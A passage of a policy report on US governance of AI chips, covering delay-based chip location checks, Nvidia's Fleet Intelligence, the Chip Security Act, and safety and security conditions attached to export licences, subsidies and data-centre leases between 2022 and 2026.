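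The main argument against the power is that a government could abuse it, and Lin's findings show that this fear is realistic. But the executive branch can already cut off an AI developer under sabotage and export laws that contain no AI safety standard. A specific law would give courts a standard to enforce. It would reduce the danger of abuse only if Congress also prevented officials from using the older powers whenever the new one didn't give them the result they wanted.

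## Can chips show where they are and what they are used for?

An export licence for AI chips names a destination, but officials have few ways to check that the chips stay there. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the machines, but smugglers can prepare for a visit. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes an American case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls, can't keep up with smuggling at its current scale without help from technology.

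Engineers have looked for ways the chip itself can provide evidence of its location and use. Nvidia already offers customers a tool that checks where a chip is. Licences that would switch a chip off, and records that would expose a secret training run, are still proposals.

### Measuring distance by delay

The most developed way to locate a chip relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The chip holds a secret key that it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key lets anyone check the signature. The test then has four steps:

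1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is therefore at most:

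d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 km away at its closest. A round trip of 30 milliseconds only puts the chip within 3,000 km, a range that includes Guangzhou.

A slow reply doesn't prove that anyone moved the chip, because cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip 300 km away could in theory reply in 3 milliseconds but might take 8, so the server could only place it within 800 km. These delays always make a chip look further away than it is. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't make it arrive early, so a fast reply still shows that the chip is near the server.

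The operator can tighten the estimate by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, or by adding servers close to the data centres. Locating chips near a border remains difficult. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in. The fibre figure also understates how far away a chip could be, because radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A smuggler with a chain of microwave links could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away.

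The scheme fails if someone extracts the secret key. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then answer the challenges while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Without the key, a relay in Malaysia would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, and the extra distance would show up as delay. The regulator also has to trust whoever runs the server to report its position and timings honestly. A chip that its owner keeps offline sends no reply, so the scheme needs a rule about silence, such as a deadline after which the exporter must account for the chip.

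### The tool Nvidia already offers

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported in 2025, citing Reuters, that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres in a similar way to guard against theft. The independent experts Reuters consulted thought it was feasible to identify which country a chip is in this way.

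Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. EconoTimes reports in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) that the tool combines readings from the servers with communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

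That is a real deployment, but Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the tool works against smuggling. To show that, Nvidia would have to publish how often the tool wrongly flags an honest customer and how often it misses a chip that has moved. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how the location checks will work, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't disclosed any penalties. Nvidia does have some leverage, since it has reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

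The larger weakness is that Nvidia is checking its own customers. It loses a buyer whenever it finds a smuggler, and the data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. A government could fix this fairly cheaply by running its own challenge servers or paying an independent body to run them.

### Reports, licences and training records

An export licence may also limit who uses a chip and for what. The technology for checking this is much less mature.

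A chip can produce a signed report on its own state, a process called attestation. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the basic software that controls the chip and signs it with the secret key. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint. Anyone who knows the correct fingerprint can confirm that the chip is genuine and its software intact. Nvidia sells attestation today, and TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence uses it on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

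This confirms how the machine is set up, but a regulator would also want to know what the customer is computing. The chip could fingerprint the customer's program too. However, a fingerprint only identifies a program that the checker has seen before, and AI laboratories change their training code constantly. An approved program could also run on forbidden data.

Chips' activity patterns provide looser evidence of what they are used for. Thousands of chips that run near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model, while chips that serve customers have busy and quiet hours. This distinction is weakening because developers now do much of their training by having a model generate answers and scoring them, which looks a lot like serving customers. Fleet Intelligence already collects performance readings, but Nvidia offers them to help customers manage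 their equipment, and they don't prove what anyone is computing.

A usage licence would give the regulator more control, because the chip would stop working without one. The regulator would sign a file that names the chip and limits how much computation it can do. The chip would check the signature and count its operations against that limit. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in about 30 days of continuous work. The owner would then request another licence, and the regulator could refuse if the chip had moved. Counting operations is safer than setting an expiry date, because whoever controls the machine may be able to turn back its clock.

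Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Tom's Hardware judged that stopping an unlicensed chip from starting would be significantly harder than locating it. It would also be much riskier, because an attack that took the licensing system offline could stop legitimate data centres, and a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could license every smuggled chip.

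The most ambitious proposals would verify large training runs, relying on the fact that such runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 chips of the kind in the last example for about 290 days at 40% of full speed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer would keep a record of the run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check the record.

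The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them took part in an undeclared run. Each chip the inspectors pick has a 99% chance of having had no part in it, so the chance that a sample of 300 misses the run entirely is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. But the inspectors have to know about all 100,000 chips. If the developer secretly puts the 1,000 in another building, no sample from the main site will find them, so a reliable register of chips and their locations has to come first. Shavit and two colleagues have tested ways to check training records on small models such as GPT-2, but the full scheme remains a proposal for frontier models. Rival states might also use such records to check an agreement.

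### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act. House members introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill responded to a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The same month, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

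In June 2026 Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised text as an addition to the House version of the annual defence bill. It would require any listed data-centre chip that a company exports, or moves within a foreign country, to have a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site;
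- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips;
- the signal-delay test;
- anything else that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could impose different mechanisms in different regions. That makes sense, because an American cloud company's data centre in Norway is a smaller risk than a new reseller in Malaysia. But the law might then never require a signal-delay test anywhere. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections could be predictable enough for a smuggler to move chips in or out beforehand, whereas nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording does allow predictable inspections, and the dummy servers in the warehouse suggest that smugglers would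 exploit them. The department could solve this by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations.

Lawmakers have weakened the bill since its introduction. The earliest provisions in the table come from Rehman's account and a marked-up draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
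| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | At the department's discretion |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms afterwards | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

If Congress passed the June text in December 2026, chips would need a first mechanism by December 2027, but stronger ones might not follow until about the end of 2030. The 2025 wording listed "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, among the methods for the department to study. The June text doesn't mention it, so the bill now concentrates on where chips are rather than what they are used for.

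The June text also does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the chip. The department could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign competitors whose chips escape the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Exporters might get easier access to some countries in return for accepting the mechanisms, because the department would have to report on whether it could relax controls for chips that carry them.

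### From committee to the defence bill

Supporters want to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-July, the Senate's package of changes to its version was due to include the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the sale and maintenance of chipmaking machines in China.

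Measures in the Senate package may not become law. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, as Lawfare recounts. Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the three new measures.

A scandal at Nvidia then improved the bill's chances. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after President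 Trump lobbied the board.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and the Commerce Department has put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. Megaspeed says it follows the law. Jensen Huang says he never believed Alice Huang was a spy. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, reports that he conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

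House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers have circulated new wording for several of the bills, and AI OVERWATCH would now permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act is also still before Congress.

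As of 3 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. The House had not passed it as a separate bill, and the leaders of the armed services committees were still negotiating the final defence bill at the end of November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI and so isn't a neutral forecaster, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass as high as 65%. Even if he is right, those measures might not include the Chip Security Act.

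### Does tracking work, and is it worth the cost?

The industry's first objection was technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The company's decision two weeks later to require tracking is better evidence than his account, and shows that basic tracking is feasible, though not that it can withstand a determined smuggler.

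Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. Nvidia supplies Fleet Intelligence for free, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, found in September that the signal-delay test was the cheapest of the bill's main options. A server can test thousands of chips automatically, while sending inspectors abroad costs money on every visit. Smaller cloud companies would still bear some of the burden, because they would have to keep the software running and explain every chip that failed to respond.

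Nvidia has also questioned whether tracking is needed. In October it said that authorities and journalists had found only an "insignificant" amount of diversion, tiny compared with the computing power China already has. An amount that is small for China as a whole could still be large for a single laboratory. At $30,000 a chip, $1 billion worth of smuggled chips would be about 33,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and compulsory tracking would start to provide one.

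The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives say compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and that trade groups warn it would give Chinese competitors more of the world market. A foreign government may reasonably dislike having its data centres report to Washington. Supporters reply that buyers have few good alternatives. FDD Action quotes a former American official, Chris McGuire, who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects a 17-fold gap by 2027. If he is right, few buyers would give up that much performance to avoid a location check. His forecast could fail if Chinese chips improve faster, which is presumably why the bill includes an annual review of foreign competition.

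### The back-door dispute with China

China has already treated tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors (hidden ways to access or control a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

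Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued a few days later that building in kill switches would help hackers and hostile states, because nobody can guarantee that only the right people will use them. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20, according to press reports that August. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so its security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

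Reber's argument is strong against a kill switch but much weaker against a location test. Signing a random number doesn't give anyone control of the chip. The test does reveal where the chip is, and a flaw in the software that handles the challenges might let someone break in, but customers already run far more complicated software on the same machines. Nvidia has made the Fleet Intelligence program open source and limited it to reading data, so suspicious customers can inspect what it does, although they can't inspect the inside of the chip in the same way.

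The bill's protection against new vulnerabilities has become slightly weaker. The July 2025 draft did not direct the department to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but the June 2026 text narrows this exception to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it. A better safeguard would be to let independent security researchers attack a mechanism before it becomes compulsory, and to publish what they find.

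Foster's planned licensing bill would give Beijing a much better argument. Washington could switch off any chip that needs its permission to keep working, however carefully the law limits that power. Allies also have reason to worry, since the June 2026 export directive cut them off from two of Anthropic's models without notice. The more closely American politicians link location checks to remote shutdown, the harder it will be to persuade foreign buyers to accept even a harmless version without shutdown. Congress could help by forbidding the department to add a shutdown function under this law. The June text contains no such ban.

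### A chip in the right place can still run a dangerous model

Even perfect location checks would not show who is using the chips. Identifying users requires contracts, payment records and identity checks, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access.

Location checks also can't show whether a model is aligned. The Chip Security Act does not apply to chips inside the United States, where the leading American laboratories do much of their work. Extending it to those chips would make little difference to alignment, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether or not the model it runs follows its developer's intentions. The chips that ran GPT-6 Astra in AISI's tests could have passed a location check during every simulated attack.

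## What safety conditions have governments attached to chips and data centres?

A government that subsidises a chip factory, leases land for a data centre or licenses a chip sale can attach conditions. The United States has done this more than any other country, in seven sets of terms between 2022 and 2026. Most are meant to keep technology away from China or to bring investment to America. Only one required developers to sign an agreement on government evaluation of their models, and the order that contained it lasted about six months.

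Governments have attached four kinds of safety conditions to chips and data centres. Conditions against theft protect chips and model weights from spies and hackers. Conditions against diversion keep chips, or the technology for making them, away from forbidden buyers. Supply conditions concern where companies build, buy and invest. Conditions on a model's own safety concern what it can do or tends to do. Governments probably impose the first two kinds often and the last rarely.

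### Subsidies for chip factories

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring chipmaking back to the United States. It provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand factories there, and a separate tax credit covered part of the cost. In return, a recipient had to promise not to expand chipmaking significantly in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, a factory in one of those countries could add no more than 5% to its capacity for advanced chips, or 10% for older types. Recipients also could not knowingly do joint research with certain foreign entities, or license technology to them, if this raised national-security concerns.

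Companies had to tell the department about planned expansions, and it could take back the whole grant if they broke the rules. Applicants seeking more than $150 million also had to submit a childcare plan for the workforce and agree to share unexpectedly high profits. So officials were willing to set terms that had little to do with chips, but they set none on the AI models that would run on them.

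Intel's grant shows which of these terms lasted. In November 2024 the department awarded the company up to $7.86 billion, to be paid as it reached construction milestones. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. The Trump administration then used the remaining $5.7 billion, plus $3.2 billion from a military chip programme, to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9% of the company. The government took no board seat. It got the right to buy another 5%, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business, which discourages the company from selling it.

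Intel announced that the deal removed the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on the money it had already received. An amended agreement also dropped the milestones. The administration thought taxpayers should get shares for their money, and in exchange it gave up most of its ways of checking what the money built. Intel still cannot spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks. It also cannot expand in certain countries, probably because Congress had written those limits into the act.

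### The order on federal land

The one clear condition on models came on 14 January 2025, six days before President Biden left office. His Executive Order 14141, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites for frontier AI data centres, if possible. Developers would lease the land at market value, own the buildings and pay all the costs. The main benefit to them was speed, since agencies would expedite the permits, if possible by the end of 2025, and help connect the sites to the electricity grid.

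The leases would require developers to secure enough new clean power to match a site's use hour by hour. Developers would also have to buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in America, or plan to make such chips usable in their data centres. They would have to report their investors and exclude any that the departments objected to on security grounds. To prevent theft, they would have to follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that explicitly covered model weights.

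Developers also had to sign a memorandum with the American AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of their models. These would assess "national-security or other significant risks", which could include loss of control. The requirement covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere and only served to customers from federal land. A separate clause required developers to collaborate, where appropriate, on recurring assessments of their models' implications for national security. A White House fact sheet listed better AI safety among the order's benefits.

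That is a counterexample, but a modest one. The order set no minimum score for models, gave the institute no power to delay a release, and didn't require anyone to publish results. A developer whose model did badly in an evaluation would only have had to keep cooperating. The departments could also leave out terms that they thought conflicted with national defence or the public interest. The rules against theft were firmer. The Defense Department was to issue regulations within a year to protect the computing hardware on its sites, and a developer that guarded its chips badly could have faced a penalty.

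Even so, the clause would have made evaluation an obligation. The institute's existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, and either company could end its agreement without losing anything it had been given. Withdrawing would have been much harder for a company with billions of dollars of equipment on leased federal land.

The clause never reached that stage. The order set a deadline of the end of March 2025 for the departments to invite bids, but the Energy Department was still asking for ideas in April, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Eyes Federal Deserts for Massive AI Data Center Boom* (2025). President Trump revoked the order on 23 July, 190 days after Biden issued it and more than five months before its target date for starting construction. Trump's replacement, in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, offers loans,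 grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements for data-centre projects, but drops the evaluation agreement.

Trump revoked Biden's broader order on safe AI on his first day in office, according to the legal database CounselStack. His administration left the land order in force for six months before revoking it, perhaps because it also wanted data centres on federal land. It probably objected more to the order's terms on clean energy and labour than to the evaluation clause, but the revocation removed them all.

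### The diffusion framework

The Commerce Department had issued a much larger set of conditions in the same week. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion controlled where the world's advanced AI chips could go. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

The framework divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau would nearly always be refused. Every other country faced a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts this at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A country could double its cap by giving the American government assurances. Small orders, up to about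 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the cap.

A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user". In each country where it won approval, its limit would grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, to about 320,000 H100s. Companies from the allied countries could get a single approval for data centres in most of the world. They then had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the allied group, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

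These approvals came with the most detailed security terms any government has attached to AI chips. A data centre had to meet the security standard for the American government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that someone would answer within 15 minutes. Staff with unescorted access needed vetting for ties to Chinese government or military bodies.

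The framework tried to slow the theft of model weights. It required a cap on how fast each connection with access to the weights could send data out. If the cap was high enough for a thief to copy the weights within six months, the connection had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For example, copying two terabytes of weights in six months would require a rate of about 127 kilobytes a second. Ordinary file transfers are much faster than that, so almost any general-purpose connection would have needed such an interface.

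To prevent diversion, companies had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, and let BIS inspect their records on the premises. Companies approved for a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they would verify that chips hadn't left that country. The framework suggested measuring signal delays to nearby servers, a method the Chip Security Act later included among its options.

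The framework also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies needed a licence to send them abroad, with exceptions for allied countries. Applications to send them to buyers elsewhere would probably be refused. The control did not apply to published weights, or to closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. A developer would have needed a licence to send its closed model to a company in Brazil, but could have published the same model for anyone to download without one.

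This makes sense for a rule against theft, because nobody can steal a model that its owner gives away, but much less sense for a rule about dangerous models. Nothing in the framework required developers to test their models before exporting or publishing them. The closest requirement was that approved companies make sure nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human-rights abuses. That restricts customers, but a misaligned model can do harm even when its customer follows the rules.

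Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the end of the framework, and officials were told not to enforce it. The announcement cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the framework had "downgraded". It did not argue that the security terms were ineffective, and they had not yet been tested in practice.

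All three likely causes were present. The government had changed in January. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* reports that Oracle and Nvidia had warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that seven Republican senators repeated the warning in April. Foreign policy affected the timing. Capacity's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware* reports that the announcement coincided with Trump's visit to the Middle East, and that Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia hours later. The change of government was probably the main reason the framework ended, while the industry warnings and foreign policy explain more about what replaced it.

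The new rule the department had promised took 18 months to arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the framework in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if the required reports are made. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export rules. Officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau's announcement described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

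According to Holland & Knight, the American government dropped both its control on model weights and its approval programme for data centres. This also ended the requirements for windowless rooms, annual audits and slow connections. So the government now checks more closely who rents a foreign data centre's chips, but it has dropped a general standard for how well that data centre must protect a model from theft.

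### Deals with the Gulf states

Instead of setting caps, the Trump administration negotiated with one country at a time. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department said both had to meet security and reporting requirements. American law keeps the details of export licences confidential, so outsiders can't compare those requirements with the ones the department had just abandoned.

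The best-documented condition is financial. According to Tom's Hardware, licences for Nvidia and a smaller chipmaker, Cerebras, required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. Tom's Hardware argues that such terms would double the cost of the chips for other countries. That overstates the cost, because the investor would own part of an American data centre. But a country with little capital would struggle to fund the matching investment.

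The Commerce Department considered making this a general policy. Under its draft rules of March 2026, it would have quickly approved orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. Larger buyers would have had to disclose their business activities and possibly accept American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more under one operator in one country, the buyer would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The reported terms did not require a safety evaluation, even for a project of that size, which would be big enough to train a frontier model.

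The US eased its terms for the UAE in July 2026, when BIS moved the country into a group normally reserved for close allies. The bureau cited the UAE's military support and its commitment to prevent diversion, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Government agencies and approved companies there can now receive advanced chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight approved American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. To keep it after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again.

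BIS judges other applicants case by case, on national security, foreign policy and their record of complying with export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the application process "undefined". Officials can therefore ask an applicant for almost anything, including an evaluation of the models it plans to run, but companies can't prepare for unwritten conditions. The matching investments remain part of the deal. The US loosened the conditions for foreign policy reasons 14 months after the first agreement, with no change of government.

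### Exports as a policy goal

On 23 July 2025, the day Trump revoked the order on federal land, the White House published its AI Action Plan. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 proposed federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Another order that day created the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad as one package.

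Groups of companies propose packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. The winners get diplomatic support and help with government loans and guarantees. They must follow export controls and include measures for the security and cybersecurity of the models in their packages. A company could meet the security requirement by testing whether attackers can hijack its model, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But the order doesn't require a government evaluation, and security measures might not reveal a model that misbehaves without being attacked. The department asked for public comments on the programme that October.

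The conditions on chip sales to China had the least to do with safety. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. It relented in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales that it licensed. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation. If selling the chips to China endangers national security, a payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the danger. The legal basis was also weak, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids fees for licence applications.

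The 15% share brought in very little, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October. Even if all of those sales were in China, 15% would be only $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received a 25% cut. The government arranged to collect the money as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, which avoids calling it an export tax. A BIS rule of January 2026 added more conventional conditions. Exporters have to show that American customers have enough chips, and China's total can't exceed half of what American customers receive. Buyers need procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, and the rule forbids military use.

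The January rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export and check that they are no faster than the licence allows. This is the only one of the seven cases in which an outside body must test the product itself, in this case hardware, before a sale.

### Which conditions lasted

The table lists the main terms. "Supply" includes requirements to invest in the United States or to serve American customers first.

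| Case | What the government gave | Main terms | Who checked | Kind of condition | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | Factory subsidies | Little expansion in China and three other countries | Commerce Department | Diversion, supply | Ten years from each award |
| Federal-land order, January 2025 | Leases and faster permits | Secure weights, American chips, an evaluation agreement | Defense and Energy departments, AI Safety Institute | Theft, supply, model safety | 190 days |
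| Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Access to chips abroad | Secure data centres, chip counts, caps | BIS and outside assessors | Theft, diversion, supply | Never enforced |
| Gulf agreements, from May 2025 | Chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting; matching investment from the UAE | BIS | Theft, diversion, supply | Eased for the UAE after 14 months |
| Exports programme, July 2025 | Loans and diplomatic help | Cybersecurity, compliance with export controls | Commerce and other departments | Theft, diversion | No end date in the order |
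| China sales, from August 2025 | Export licences | A share of revenue; from 2026, limits on volume and users | BIS and testing laboratories | Diversion, supply | 15% share overtaken by new terms within months |
| Intel stake, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | Shares, limits on expansion abroad | Commerce Department | Diversion, supply | No end date announced |

The cases only partly support the guess about which conditions are common and which are rare. Six of the seven include conditions against diversion, and one includes a condition on the safety of the model itself. Four include conditions against theft, but the two detailed sets, both issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, are no longer in force. Of the other two, the Gulf requirements are confidential, and the exports order mentions cybersecurity only in general terms. Supply conditions also appear in six cases, and they have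 become more ambitious, moving from building factories at home to collecting matching investments from abroad.

The lack of safety conditions partly reflects who the recipients were. Intel makes chips and G42 runs data centres, and neither necessarily controls how another company trains a model. Only the order on federal land was addressed to companies that would train frontier models on the site, so it was the natural place for an evaluation clause. But the diffusion framework also applied to such companies, and its rules on model weights covered details as fine as connection speed but did not address what the model could do.

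Evaluation conditions could still last. Washington has tried only one, in an executive order that an outgoing president signed in his last week and Trump later revoked. The diffusion framework, which had no evaluation clause, was also revoked, for much the same reason. The CHIPS Act's limits on expanding in China are in statute, and they have survived a change of president and the rewriting of Intel's grant. If Congress had put an evaluation agreement in the same act, Trump could not have revoked it by signing an order.

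## Should support for domestic chipmaking depend on AI safety standards?

Congress could require AI safety evaluations as a condition of its next chip subsidy. It isn't obvious that it should, because a factory in Arizona makes the same chips for careful and reckless AI developers. Supporters of such a condition have to show that public support gives the government influence over AI safety that it would otherwise lack. Their proposals usually cover land, permits and electricity for data centres as well as grants for factories.

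### What the state can ask for in return

*Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that AI security suffers from a market failure. AI developers are racing each other, and one that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers may fall behind those that don't. If the government offers all of them something they badly want, on the condition that they have good security, then security no longer puts a developer at a disadvantage. IFP would offer faster permits and help with financing power plants, in zones where companies could build computing clusters of at least five gigawatts.

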